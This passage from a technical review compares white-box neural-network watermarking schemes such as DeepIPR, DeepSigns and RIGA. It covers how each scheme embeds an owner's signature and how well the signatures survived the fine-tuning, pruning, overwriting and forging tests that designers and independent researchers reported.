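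Training minimises one minus the structural similarity (a measure of how alike two pictures look) between the actual and intended outputs. The designers regard a score above 0.75 as clear evidence of the logo. The owner can then seek access to the weights and read the signature. Adding both marks left DCGAN's image quality on CIFAR-10 essentially unchanged but made training take 26% longer. Nearly all of that increase came from the logo, with the sign loss adding about one percentage point.

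### Scales computed from a secret passport

In DeepIPR, the scheme from which IPR-GAN borrowed its loss, the owner needs a secret to read the signs. Fan and colleagues replaced the stored scale and shift with numbers computed from two passports:

$$\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\beta)$$

W stands for the filters of the preceding convolutional layer, and the asterisk for convolution. Each passport has the same shape as the layer's normal input. The owner passes it through the filters, and each filter produces a grid of numbers. The average of that grid is the scale (or the shift) for the filter's channel.

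Suppose a layer has two incoming channels and filters that cover a single position, and the passport's channels average 0.5 and −0.2. A filter with weights 0.4 and −0.5 has a scale of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so its bit is 1. A filter with weights −0.6 and 0.1 has a scale of −0.3 − 0.02 = −0.32, so its bit is 0. For larger filters, the owner can add up the weights for each incoming channel, multiply each sum by the average of the matching passport channel, and add the results. This gives the scale, apart from small effects at the edges, because convolution and averaging only add and multiply by constants.

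In the last convolutional layer of the designers' AlexNet, an image classifier, a passport contains 16,384 numbers, but the scales depend mainly on 256 channel averages. The passport works much like the secret matrix in Uchida and colleagues' scheme, except that the owner applies it to each filter separately instead of averaging the filters first. Each bit therefore belongs to one filter, and the order of the filters determines the order of the bits.

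Fan and colleagues considered three ways to make a passport. The simplest is to fill it with random numbers between −1 and 1. The second is to feed a picture, such as a company logo, through a trained network of the same structure and use the activations at each layer as that layer's passport. The third, which they preferred, uses a set of pictures and picks one at random for each layer, which gives N^L combinations for N pictures and L layers. According to their code page, they drew 20 pictures from the test data, which gives only 8,000 combinations when three layers have passports, as in their AlexNet. A thief who had the pictures could try every combination, so the protection depends on keeping them secret.

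Fan and colleagues also wanted to protect the owner from insiders, such as a former employee who leaves with the model and its passport and founds a rival company. They added the sign loss, with a margin of 0.1, so that the signs of the computed scales encode a text chosen by the owner. A layer with 256 channels holds 32 characters, and random bits fill any unused space. The example on the code page is "this is my signature", which Yan and colleagues later reused.

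The designers expected the signs to persist because a scale near zero makes its channel's output vanish. They thought the gradient would then vanish too, so the scale "loses momentum" before it can change sign. They acknowledged that they had not yet proved this, and the argument seems incomplete. The derivative of γx̂ + β with respect to γ is x̂, which does not shrink as γ approaches zero. If the channel feeds straight into ReLU, the gradient disappears when β is negative, because ReLU then blocks the whole channel, but when β is positive, training can still move the scale across zero. In a model released without its passport, a thief's fine-tuning doesn't involve the passport's scales. They change only as the filters drift, so their stability depends on how far the filters move compared with the margin.

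Fan and colleagues offer three arrangements, which differ in whether users receive the passport:

| Arrangement | What users receive | Extra training time | Extra running time | How the owner verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public passport | The model with passport layers, and the passport | 15–30% | About 10% | The passport is already in use |
| Private passport | An ordinary model | 100–125% | None | Adds the passport layers to the suspect model |
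| Private passport and trigger images | An ordinary model | 100–150% | None | Queries the model first, then adds the passport layers |

With a public passport, the model doesn't work properly unless the user supplies the passport. This should deter casual misuse, but every legitimate user has to guard the passport, and any of them could leak it. With a private passport, the model has two sets of scales and shifts during training, an ordinary public set and one that comes from the passport. For every batch of images, the training procedure computes the task loss once with each set and adds the sign loss for the passport's scales. Training takes about twice as long because the filters have to work well with both sets. The owner then releases the filters with the public set and keeps the passports.

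### Two tests of ownership

Fan, Ng and colleagues, in *DeepIPR*, the journal version, describe two checks on a passport. It must reveal the agreed signature, and the model must still perform well with it. To carry out the checks with a private passport, the owner adds the passport layers to the suspect model and computes the scales from the suspect's own filters. The signature test compares the signs of these scales with the owner's text. The accuracy test runs the model on test images with the scales and shifts from the passport, and requires

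$$|A - A_{\mathrm{target}}| \le \varepsilon$$

where A is the accuracy with the passport, A_target the accuracy that the owner expects, and ε the largest acceptable difference.

The second test guards against forgery. A forger can defeat Uchida and colleagues' scheme by changing only the key, because the secret matrix plays no part in classifying images and a forged one doesn't affect the model's accuracy. A passport, however, sets the scale and shift of every channel in its layer, and a random one reduced the designers' CIFAR-10 classifiers to about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. A forger therefore has to find a passport that gives his own signs and also lets the model classify images correctly.

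Fan and colleagues state as a proposition that forgery is impossible under these conditions. But one of the conditions is that accuracy falls by more than ε with any forged passport, so the proposition assumes that forgers cannot find passports that preserve accuracy. That assumption has to be tested by experiment. They set ε at 3 percentage points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18 after seeing how well their own forgeries performed. The threshold for ResNet-18 is generous, because their network reached 94.62% on CIFAR-10 with a public passport, and a forged passport that gave 75% would therefore pass.

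A genuine passport can also pass one test and fail the other. If a thief retrains the model to recognise different objects, the original accuracy is no longer a suitable target, so Zhang and colleagues recommend relying on the signature. The signs may also be damaged while the model still works well with the passport. The BER measures only the signature test, so a high BER doesn't by itself show that a passport scheme has failed both tests.

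### A passport branch with its own statistics

Private passports work badly with batch normalisation, which uses each batch's own mean and standard deviation during training but fixed running averages of them afterwards. The public scales and the passport's scales give the following layers quite different signals, so the averages over both don't match either. Fan and colleagues found that the model looked accurate during training but performed much worse on test images. They switched to group normalisation, which calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each input and so needs no running averages.

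That switch has a price even without a watermark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced batch with group normalisation in an unprotected ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 76.60% to 72.43%. Passport-aware Normalization avoids the switch by giving each branch its own mean and standard deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \begin{cases} \gamma_0 \, \dfrac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0} + \beta_0 & \text{ordinary branch} \\[2ex] \gamma_1 \, \dfrac{x-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + \beta_1 & \text{passport branch} \end{cases}$$

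Training alternates between the two branches, which share the same convolutional filters. When images go through the ordinary branch, only the task loss adjusts the filters. When they go through the passport branch, the sign loss adjusts them as well. By default each branch gets half the training, but in a test on three-dimensional shapes, a 10% share was enough to keep the passport branch's accuracy above 99%. Before release, the owner removes the passport branch and its statistics, leaving a network of the usual structure. The watermark then remains only in the filters, which still respond to the secret passport with the right signs.

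The second change concerns how the passport determines the scale. As in DeepIPR, the owner passes the passport through the filters and averages the result for each channel. Zhang and colleagues then send these averages, r, through two small trainable layers:

$$r_\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\gamma), \qquad \gamma_1 = w_2^{T}\, g(w_1^{T} r_\gamma)$$

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two layers, and g is a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The same two layers compute the shift β₁ from the second passport. The owner reads the signature from the signs of r, before the two layers are applied, rather than from the final scales. The sign loss acts on the averages from both passports, so each channel can carry two bits instead of one.

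In DeepIPR, r is the scale itself, so the network must use whatever sign the message requires. *CHIP* calls sign matching a strong constraint that can interfere with the filters' feature extraction and reduce accuracy in both branches. The two small layers relax this constraint because they can turn a negative average into a positive scale if the task requires one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the versions on ResNet-18. The first number in each pair is the accuracy of the released model, and the second is the accuracy with the correct passport:

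| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, batch normalisation | 95.15% | 76.60% |
| Unprotected, group normalisation | 93.67% | 72.43% |
| DeepIPR, batch normalisation | 21.99% / 10.60% | 1.90% / 3.10% |
| DeepIPR, group normalisation | 92.46% / 91.46% | 67.19% / 64.51% |
| Separate statistics only | 94.04% / 93.56% | 73.84% / 72.49% |
| Separate statistics and trainable layers | 94.25% / 93.66% | 74.40% / 73.54% |

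Almost all of the improvement comes from the separate statistics. The trainable layers add about half a percentage point to the released model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, and one point to the accuracy with the passport.

The comparison probably makes DeepIPR look worse than necessary. Zhang and colleagues put passports in every normalisation layer, whereas Fan and colleagues used them only in the last block of ResNet-18. Fan and colleagues' released model with a private passport reached 72.15% accuracy on CIFAR-100, about the same as their unprotected network with group normalisation. When Zhang and colleagues restricted their own scheme to the last three normalisation layers, it reached 76.22%. This gap of about four points is nearly the same as the gap between batch and group normalisation in unprotected networks. For an owner willing to mark only a few late layers, the main advantage of Zhang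 and colleagues' scheme is therefore that the network can keep batch normalisation.

In the signature test of both schemes, the owner averages the filters' responses to a passport and reads the signs. Passport-aware Normalization adds an obstacle only in the accuracy test, where a forger would also have to deal with the two small layers and the separate statistics.

### Average activations of selected classes

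DeepSigns puts the message in activations because these depend on both the model and its input. Rouhani and colleagues argue that weights have limited room for a message and that others can too easily overwrite one stored there. In the white-box form of their scheme, the owner marks the activations that a hidden layer produces for certain classes of image.

If a hidden layer has M neurons, each image produces M activations, which can be treated as a point in M-dimensional space. Images of the same class tend to form a cluster. The designers model these clusters together as a Gaussian mixture, in which each class has its own bell-shaped distribution around a centre. They chose this model because it fits hidden activations reasonably well, and they note that another distribution could replace it.

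The owner selects one or more classes to carry the message and fills a secret matrix A with random numbers from a normal distribution. The matrix has M rows and N columns, where N is the number of bits per class. If μ is the centre of a selected class, written as a row of M numbers, then

$$G = \sigma(\mu A)$$

gives N numbers between 0 and 1. Those above 0.5 become 1 and the others 0. The calculation is the same as in Uchida and colleagues' scheme, with average activations in place of average weights.

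Training adds two terms to the task loss, each multiplied by 0.01. One is the cross-entropy between G and the signature. The other shapes the clouds:

$$L_1 = \sum_{i \in T} \lVert \mu_i - f_i(x) \rVert^2 \;-\; \sum_{i \in T,\ j \notin T} \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

T is the set of selected classes, and f_i(x) is the list of activations for an image x of class i. The first sum pulls the activations of each selected class towards its centre. Training adjusts the centres as separate variables, but the owner later estimates them from activations. If the activations drifted away from their centre, the owner could not recover the message stored there. The second sum pushes the selected centres away from those of other classes, so that the owner can move them without mixing up the classes. An earlier version by Rouhani and colleagues pushed individual activations, instead of the centres, away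 from the other classes.

The second sum also lets the loss fall without limit as the centres move apart, so only the small multiplier and the rest of the training keep them from spreading too far. In the designers' tests, accuracy fell from 98.54% to 98.13% on handwritten digits and rose slightly on CIFAR-10. They did not report a test of the hidden-layer version on ImageNet, where Lukas and colleagues later measured an accuracy drop of more than three points.

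To extract the signature, the owner takes three steps:

1. The owner runs the suspect model on the secret inputs, which are ordinary training images from the selected classes, and records the hidden layer's activations. The designers used 1% of the training data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10.
2. The owner averages the activations for each selected class to estimate its centre. If the images vary independently, an average over 500 varies only about 1/22 as much as the activations for a single image.
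3. The owner multiplies the estimated centres by A, turns the results into bits and compares them with the signature.

The owner averages activations over images separately for each neuron, so the third number in the centre always comes from the third neuron. The owner multiplies that number by the third row of A.

Rouhani and colleagues claim ownership if the BER is zero in any marked layer. This is much stricter than the threshold Yan and colleagues later used, but a zero BER is still weak evidence when the message is short. In two of the three hidden-layer test models used by Rouhani and colleagues, each selected class carried only four bits. If the owner marks a single class, an unrelated model has a one-in-sixteen chance of matching all four.

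The results also don't clearly show the promised gain in capacity. DeepSigns embedded up to 64 bits in a layer of a digit recogniser and up to 128 in CIFAR-10 models. Beyond those limits, accuracy fell and errors appeared. Uchida and colleagues had embedded 256 bits in one layer's weights, although DeepSigns can mark several layers.

### Signs of a captioning network's hidden state

IPR-IC protects image-captioning models. Lim, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell*, first tried DeepIPR's passports on such a model. The passports lowered its CIDEr-D score, which measures how well captions agree with human ones, from 94.30 to 84.45 on the MS-COCO image collection. A forged passport hardly changed the result, so the accuracy test could not distinguish it from a genuine one. The researchers concluded that protection should be in the part of the network that generates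 the caption.

That part is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. An image classifier gives the LSTM a description of the picture, and the LSTM produces a caption one word at a time. Each step passes the next a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which summarises the information needed to choose the next word. In the designers' model, the hidden state has 512 numbers, each between −1 and 1.

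IPR-IC has two protections in the same place, a secret key and a signature. At every step, the model adds the key to the previous hidden state or multiplies the two, number by number:

$$h_{t-1} \;\rightarrow\; K + h_{t-1} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_{t-1} \;\rightarrow\; K \times h_{t-1}$$

The model is trained with the key, so it writes poor captions without it. The owner can build the key into the model or give it to customers, who then supply it with each picture.

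The owner makes a key of +1s and −1s by converting a text into bits and multiplying them by a random sequence of +1s and −1s generated from a seed. Lim and colleagues added the multiplication because similar texts give similar keys. The letters A and C, for instance, differ in only one bit. But multiplying two texts by the same sequence doesn't change how many bits differ, so the multiplication helps only if a forger has to guess the seed as well as the text.

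The key also gives little protection once a thief has both it and the weights. An LSTM first multiplies the hidden state by weights and adds biases, so a thief can build the key into the model. If the key is multiplied with the hidden state, the thief reverses the signs of the appropriate weights; if it is added, the thief changes the biases. The resulting model writes the same captions without a separate key. The signature matters in such cases because the owner needs evidence that doesn't depend on the key remaining in place.

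The signature uses the sign loss again, this time on the hidden state:

$$L_{\mathrm{sign}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(\gamma - h_i g_i,\ 0)$$

N is the size of the hidden state, g_i is +1 or −1 for each bit, and γ is now the margin instead of a normalisation scale. To verify ownership, the owner gives the suspect model an image, lets it generate a caption, reads the signs of the hidden state and converts them to text. A hidden state of 512 numbers can hold 64 characters. Unlike DeepSigns, the scheme needs no secret set of inputs for verification, because training pushes the hidden state towards the same signs for every image. The designers do not specify at which word the owner should read the state.

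Fixing the signs of the hidden state constrains the network more than fixing the signs of scales, because a scale is a single stored number, while the hidden state changes with every picture and every word. If all its signs are fixed, the network can express differences only by how far each number lies from zero, and loses half of its range. Even so, the effect was moderate. With the two versions of the key, the CIDEr-D scores on MS-COCO were 91.40 and 91.60, about 3% below the unprotected model. Training took 21 minutes longer than the original 20 hours.

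Lim and colleagues avoided the weights because they had found that an attacker could change a signature there by reordering the channels, which leaves the output the same. They expected the hidden state to be safer because it is an output of the LSTM cell. But the owner also reads its 512 numbers, one from each unit, in a fixed order. An attacker who reorders the units, together with the weights that connect them to the rest of the network, also reorders the signs.

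## What the designers tested and reported

The designers attacked their own watermarks before publishing them, mostly by fine-tuning, pruning or overwriting the marked model, and nearly always found that the signature survived. These results are good evidence that a white-box watermark survives ordinary changes to the values of a network's weights, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of change, because each team chose its own attacks and several of those attacks damaged the model more than the signature.

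The table gives each result as its authors reported it in the year shown. The DeepSigns figures come from the 2018 preprint by Rouhani and colleagues, and the DeepIPR figures come from *[Extended version] Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) by Fan, Ng and Chan. "Not tested" means the paper describes no such test. For the three schemes marked "not reviewed", the comparison relies on a 2022 summary by Yan and colleagues. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

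| Scheme and year | Marked models | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Overwriting | Forging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida et al., 2017 | Wide residual network on CIFAR-10, 256 bits | Second training run: BER 0%, accuracy up 0.3 points | 65% of the marked layer: BER 0%; 80%: BER 0.8%; accuracy not reported | 256 new bits: BER 0.4–30.9%; accuracy not reported | Not tested |
| DeepSigns, 2018 | Digit recogniser and small CIFAR-10 network, 4 bits each; wide residual network on CIFAR-10, 128 bits | 200 epochs: BER 0%; accuracy down 20.8 points on the small CIFAR-10 network, almost unchanged on the others | Message survives 80–99%; accuracy shown only in graphs | New message in the same layer: BER 0%; accuracy not reported | Not tested |
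| DeepIPR, 2019 | AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | To a new dataset: BER at most 0.09%; accuracy with private passports 0.5–5.8 points below an unmarked model | 60%: BER near 0%; accuracy down 5–25 points | Not tested | With training data: at most 84% (AlexNet) and 70% (ResNet-18) accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Passport-aware Normalization, 2020 | AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | To a new dataset: BER at most 1.7%; accuracy between 2.4 points below and 0.5 above an unmarked model | 90%: BER below 10%; accuracy shown only in graphs | Not tested | Without the passport: 44% (AlexNet) and 41% (ResNet-18) accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
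| IPR-GAN, 2021 | DCGAN, SRGAN and CycleGAN | BER 0%; DCGAN's Fréchet distance up from 26.5 to 30.5 | Not tested | BER 0%; DCGAN's Fréchet distance up from 26.5 to 35.7 | 10% of signs flipped: DCGAN's Fréchet distance up from 26 to 91 |
| RIGA, 2021 | Digit recogniser, face classifier and review classifier, 256 bits or a logo | BER above 15% only once accuracy was near chance | 95%: BER negligible on two models, about 20% on the third, whose accuracy fell to about 40% | 256 or 512 new bits: BER 0%; accuracy not reported | Not tested |
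| Greedy Residuals, 2021 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Lottery Verification, 2021 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| IPR-IC, 2022 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |

### Fine-tuning

Uchida and colleagues trained their marked network a second time on CIFAR-10 without the watermark loss. All 256 bits stayed correct, but the average watermark loss nearly doubled, from 0.000476 to 0.000866. This corresponds to a typical weighted sum, whose sign determines a bit, moving from about 7.6 to about 7.1 away from zero, so the message weakened slightly. They also marked a network trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, and retrained it on CIFAR-10. That message was weaker from the start, and a typical sum fell from about 5.1 to about 4.2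 away from zero, but all the bits stayed correct.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, largely determines how hard such a test is. Uchida and colleagues don't state the rate for this test. In a related experiment they restarted it at 0.1, which was 125 times its value at the end of the first training. If they did the same here, the test was fairly demanding. Rouhani and colleagues trained for 50, 100 and 200 epochs at the final rate of the original training, which is a gentler test.

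Even so, the accuracy of one of their three models, the small CIFAR-10 network, fell from 80.7% to 70.1% after 50 epochs and to 59.9% after 200, although the attacker used the original training data. The BER was still zero, but this is weak evidence because the message had only four bits and no thief would want such an inaccurate model. The wide residual network provides much better evidence. It carried 128 bits, all of which survived 200 epochs, while accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.8%.

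The designers of the two passport schemes instead fine-tuned their models for a new task, for example from CIFAR-10 to Caltech-101. Accuracy on the old task is no longer useful after this change, so they compared each model with an unmarked one fine-tuned the same way. The detection rates they published seem to be shares of matching bits, although both teams wrote that they counted a signature as detected only if every bit matched. Fan and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, and five all-or-nothing trials cannot give the 99.91% detection rate they reported. Their AlexNet has 896 scales in its passport layers, or 4,480 over five runs, and four wrong bits out of 4,480 would give that rate. The table therefore converts the published rates to BER on the assumption that they are shares of matching bits.

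*Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, which proposes a rival scheme, reports a slightly higher error rate for DeepIPR. After fine-tuning, up to 1.4% of the bits were wrong in DeepIPR models with passports in every normalisation layer. Both error rates are far too low to threaten a claim of ownership.

Ong and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators on the original task and found that all the signs survived but the images got worse. On one of its three test sets, for instance, SRGAN lost about three decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely an enlarged picture matches the original. They concluded that fine-tuning doesn't benefit a thief. But further training on the same task doesn't necessarily make a model worse, so the loss may be due more to their training settings, which they don't report, than to the watermark.

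### Pruning

Uchida and colleagues pruned only the marked layer and did not retrain the network afterwards. Removing the smallest 65% of the layer's weights caused no errors, and removing 80% caused two errors in the 256-bit watermark. They noted that an error-correcting code could easily repair these. They cited earlier work on compressing networks that had pruned between 16% and 78% of the weights in convolutional layers, so their test covered the range that engineers use in practice. But they gave no accuracy figures, so the test doesn't show whether their model would still have worked at 80%.

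Rouhani and colleagues pruned every layer and then retrained the remaining weights, as someone compressing a model would. They reported that the hidden-layer message survived up to 90% pruning on the digit recogniser and 99% on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere in the preprint they gave 80% for the wide residual network, so the 99% presumably applies to the small network with its four-bit message. They compared that 80% with 65% for Uchida and colleagues' scheme, but the two figures do not establish which scheme is more robust, because Uchida and colleagues pruned only one layer, did not retrain, and still found no errors at 65%.

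DeepIPR's results show the trade-off most clearly. After pruning removed 60% of the weights, nearly every watermark bit was still correct, but accuracy had dropped by 5 to 25 percentage points. Lukas and colleagues later set a five-point limit on the accuracy a successful attack could lose, and by that standard a thief would have ruined the model well before erasing the message. The watermark withstands pruning because pruning destroys what the network has learned along with the message, so it would not have the same protection against an attack that preserves the model's performance.

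### Overwriting and forging

Overwriting was the one removal attack that a designer admitted had damaged his own scheme. In preliminary experiments in 2017, Uchida and colleagues embedded a second 256-bit message on top of the first. The share of wrong bits depended on how many averaged weights the layer offered:

| Averaged weights in the marked layer | BER after overwriting |
|---|---|
| 576 | 30.9% |
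| 1,152 | 8.6% |
| 2,304 | 0.4% |

Even after the worst of these results, the owner could still show statistically that the message was there, but could not read it without strong error correction. A BER of 30.9% means 79 wrong bits out of 256, and the chance that an unrelated model would match that well is far below one in a million. The BER is also below the threshold of 43.86% that Yan and colleagues published for this scheme in 2023.

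Rouhani and colleagues increased the size of the attacker's message in four steps. They reported BERs of 30.9%, 41%, 51.1% and 52.7% for Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the last two no better than chance, and zero for DeepSigns at every step. They describe the steps as ratios, from one to four, of the new message's length to the number of weights or activations. However, the first figure is identical to Uchida and colleagues' own, which came from 256 bits and 576 weights, a ratio of only 0.44, so it is unclear what the ratio measures.

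When Ong and colleagues tested an overwriting attack on IPR-GAN, it badly damaged the visible logo, whose similarity score fell from about 0.9 to between 0.15 and 0.17 in two of the three models, but every bit of the signature remained correct. Each scale has only one sign and can hold only one bit, so successfully embedding a different signature in the same scales would have changed some of the original bits. Either the attacker tried to embed a new signature and failed, or the attacker embedded only a new logo. Ong and colleagues don't say which, and in the second case the test provides little evidence about whether the signature can withstand overwriting.

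Fan and colleagues argue that forging is always possible if the key plays no part in the model's ordinary work. They tested this on a model marked with Uchida and colleagues' scheme. Without any training data, they produced a key that extracted all 256 forged bits in 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the original training time. Both the real and the forged messages survived fine-tuning on new datasets. Ong and colleagues then forged keys for image generators marked in the same way, also with no bit errors.

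Fan and colleagues tested their passports against forgers with different amounts of knowledge. A forger who had the training data but not the passport reached at most 84% accuracy with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, compared with about 91% for the genuine passport. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 5 points when an insider who had the passport and the signs changed 10% of the signs, and by about 50 points when the insider changed half of them.

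These results depend heavily on the forger's skill and resources. *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* reported attacks on DeepIPR made without the original passport. The forgeries reached only 63% with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, about 21 points less than Fan and colleagues had managed. Forgeries against the paper's own scheme reached 44%. A better method could still succeed, and *Steganographic Passport* (2024) reported one that succeeded every time against both schemes.

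### The tests of RIGA

Among the designers of the six schemes with figures in the table, Wang and Kerschbaum tested theirs most thoroughly. They watermarked three models: LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits; Inception-V3, a large image classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces; and an LSTM that judges the sentiment of food reviews.

In the overwriting test, the designers assumed that the attacker had the original training data, understood the scheme and knew which layer held the message. Only the weights of the owner's extractor, the small network that reads the message, were secret. A real thief would rarely know this much, so a failed attack under these conditions is informative.

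To overwrite the message, the attacker embedded a new message with a new key in the marked layer in every epoch. The new message had either 256 bits, like the owner's, or 512. *RIGA* reports a BER of zero on all three models. The longer messages made the watermark loss rise faster at first, but the loss settled at about the same low level. On the digit recogniser, the same kind of attack removed Uchida and colleagues' mark but not that of DeepSigns. Replacing the key in every epoch is harsher than adding one extra message, which may explain why the attack did more damage than Uchida and colleagues had found. Attempts to overwrite one scheme's message using another scheme's method failed.

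The designers searched for a fine-tuning learning rate that would erase the message without ruining the model. They began at the original rate of 0.0001 and doubled it every ten epochs. At moderately high rates, accuracy dropped after each doubling and then partly or fully recovered, while the BER did not change noticeably. At still higher rates, the model collapsed.

They also tried REFIT, a published method for removing black-box watermarks that starts at a much higher rate and lowers it by 10% every 500 steps. They used starting rates between 0.01 and 0.05, both with the output layer intact and with its weights reset to random values. Whenever more than 15% of the bits were wrong, or the watermark loss exceeded 0.1, they recorded the model's accuracy:

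| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Starting rates that damaged the message | Accuracy once damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser | About 98% | 0.03 and above | 9–10% |
| Face classifier | About 96% | Mostly 0.02 and above | 50–52% |
| Review classifier | About 83% | 0.04 and above | 20–23% |

The accuracies in the last column are close to chance. The 15% limit also favoured the attacker, since Yan and colleagues later put RIGA's decision threshold at 42.74%. The designers give the model's accuracy at the point when the message was damaged. They don't say whether it recovered as REFIT lowered the learning rate, though a thief would care about the final accuracy.

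On the digit and face models, the message survived the pruning of up to 99% of the weights, starting with the smallest. When the designers removed the largest weights first, accuracy collapsed sooner, but the bit error rate of the message stayed negligible even with more than 95% of the weights gone. They concluded that no particular group of weights holds much of the message.

Once the largest 95% of the weights are zero, the extractor receives only numbers close to zero, and it would receive almost the same numbers from an unmarked model pruned in the same way. If it still returns the owner's signature, much of that signature probably comes from the extractor itself, which might also find the signature in the unmarked model. The designers report no tests of the extractor on unmarked models pruned just as heavily, which would be needed to rule this out.

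### How the results became a scorecard

In 2022, Yan and colleagues summarized the evidence on all nine schemes in a table of ticks and crosses. They listed only Uchida and colleagues' scheme as defeated by overwriting, and only that scheme and DeepSigns as open to forging. They listed none of the nine as defeated by pruning or fine-tuning, explaining that doing either heavily enough to erase a white-box mark would make the model perform poorly.

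For pruning and fine-tuning, the table by Yan and colleagues agrees with what the designers reported, with one exception. It lists pruning as ineffective against IPR-GAN, but Ong and colleagues had not tested pruning. The columns for overwriting and forging have weaker support. The table lists DeepIPR and Passport-aware Normalization as resistant to overwriting, but neither the 2019 preprint on DeepIPR nor the paper on Passport-aware Normalization includes an overwriting test. Yan and colleagues write that overwriting fails even to insert a new message into DeepIPR, Passport-aware Normalization, IPR-GAN or IPR-IC.

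Listing RIGA as safe from forging is harder to justify. Its extractor isn't used to classify images or reviews, so Fan and colleagues' general argument applies to RIGA as much as to DeepSigns. The timestamped commitment that Wang and Kerschbaum propose could show whose key came first, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making a second key that works.

A cross in the table can therefore mean a measured failure, an argument or an untested assumption. A tick can also cover a wide range of outcomes. Uchida and colleagues' scheme has a tick for overwriting, but the reported BERs range from 0.4% to more than 50%, depending on the layer and the length of the new message.

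The original tests don't allow a fair ranking of the schemes because their conditions differed. The messages ranged from four bits to several hundred or more, some teams retrained after pruning and others did not, and the fine-tuning tests used different tasks and learning rates. DeepSigns' zero bit error rate on a four-bit message is far weaker evidence than RIGA's on 256 bits.

### Changes that cost the thief nothing

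The designers tested whether fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting erase the message before they badly damage the model, and found that they usually don't. This finding is useful because thieves and honest users alike fine-tune and prune models. But it depends on the attack harming the model more as it gets stronger. An attacker can instead reorder a layer's neurons, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes can alter many weights by large amounts without affecting accuracy, so the attacker has no reason to limit them.

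None of the six papers with figures in the table reports testing either change, although some designers knew that the order of neurons is arbitrary. Uchida and colleagues therefore averaged over the filters of the marked layer, but their average still has a separate entry for each incoming channel, and the order of those channels follows the order of the filters in the previous layer. Their warning about network morphism also remained untested. Lim and colleagues considered reordering when they chose the hidden state rather than the weights for IPR-IC.

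Wang and Kerschbaum came closest to ruling out such changes in principle. They define a robust watermark as one that survives any transformation that doesn't depend on the key and doesn't reduce accuracy. This covers both reordering and rescaling. Yet in the digit and review models, their extractor reads individual weights in a fixed order. In their conclusion, they say they had performed "all plausible watermark detection and removal attacks", but they never reordered a layer. Yan and colleagues describe their attack, published a year later, as the first to remove white-box watermarks by reordering and rescaling.

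## Independent tests that alter the weights or forge a rival claim

Researchers other than the designers have also tried to defeat these watermarks by retraining, overwriting and forging, and they succeeded more often than the designers did. Most of their tests were on Uchida and colleagues' scheme, DeepSigns, Greedy Residuals and passports. Some of these researchers were promoting their own schemes.

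### A mark that shows in the weights

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, found that Uchida and colleagues' method changes the statistical distribution of a model's weights. An attacker can use this change to detect the watermark and work out its length in bits, then use that knowledge to overwrite it. Wang and Kerschbaum also showed analytically that the embedding method itself causes the change.

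A rough calculation shows how the spread of the averaged weights can reveal the message's length. To move a bit's weighted sum away from zero, training adds a multiple of that bit's row of the secret matrix to the averaged weights. Because the rows are random, each extra bit spreads the averages further. In Uchida and colleagues' main setting, embedding a 256-bit message increased a typical sum's distance from zero from about 2 to about 7.6. Even the smallest change to the 576 averages that achieves this makes them about 3.5 times as spread out as before. A 128-bit message of the same strength would make them about 2.2 times as spread out.

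*Model and Data Watermarking*, an overview of the field by the company Ritual, describes the overwriting step. The attacker generates a new secret matrix and uses it to embed a message while fine-tuning the model for several epochs. The attacker needs the weights, some training data and knowledge of the scheme, but not the owner's matrix. According to Ritual, the attack also seems to assume that the owner drew the matrix from a particular distribution. An owner could try a different distribution, though Uchida and colleagues' comparison showed that the choice of matrix affects how well the message embeds.

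This attack covers only one of the nine schemes. Its inventors also had an interest in the outcome, since they presented RIGA as a better alternative later the same year.

### Eleven schemes under one protocol

Lukas and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing eleven watermarking schemes against attacks drawn from 29 surveyed methods. Two of the eleven, Uchida and colleagues' scheme and DeepSigns, are among the nine white-box schemes in this report. Kerschbaum was one of the study's four authors, but the study did not include RIGA.

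The marked models were a wide residual network with 94.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 with 75.48% on ImageNet. Attackers who trained a new model to imitate the stolen one had the whole training set, rather than a third of it, but no labels.

Lukas and colleagues treated the choice of settings as a game between attacker and owner, running each attack with several settings against each scheme with several settings. A failed attack scored zero, and a successful one scored the accuracy of the resulting model. The owner then chose the setting that kept the attacker's best score as low as possible. A scheme therefore failed only if no setting available to the owner withstood the attacks, which makes it harder to blame the result on poor configuration. But the attacker in this game knows which settings erase the mark, whereas a real thief cannot check this without the key.

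The results for the two white-box schemes were almost identical:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Uchida et al. | DeepSigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | Shrinks the weights strongly, then fine-tunes | Survived | Survived |
| Weight shifting | Subtracts a multiple of the average filter, then fine-tunes | Removed | Removed |
| Retraining | Trains a new network on the stolen model's answers | Removed | Removed |
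| Transfer learning | Adapts a network trained on other images, using the stolen model's answers | Removed | Removed |
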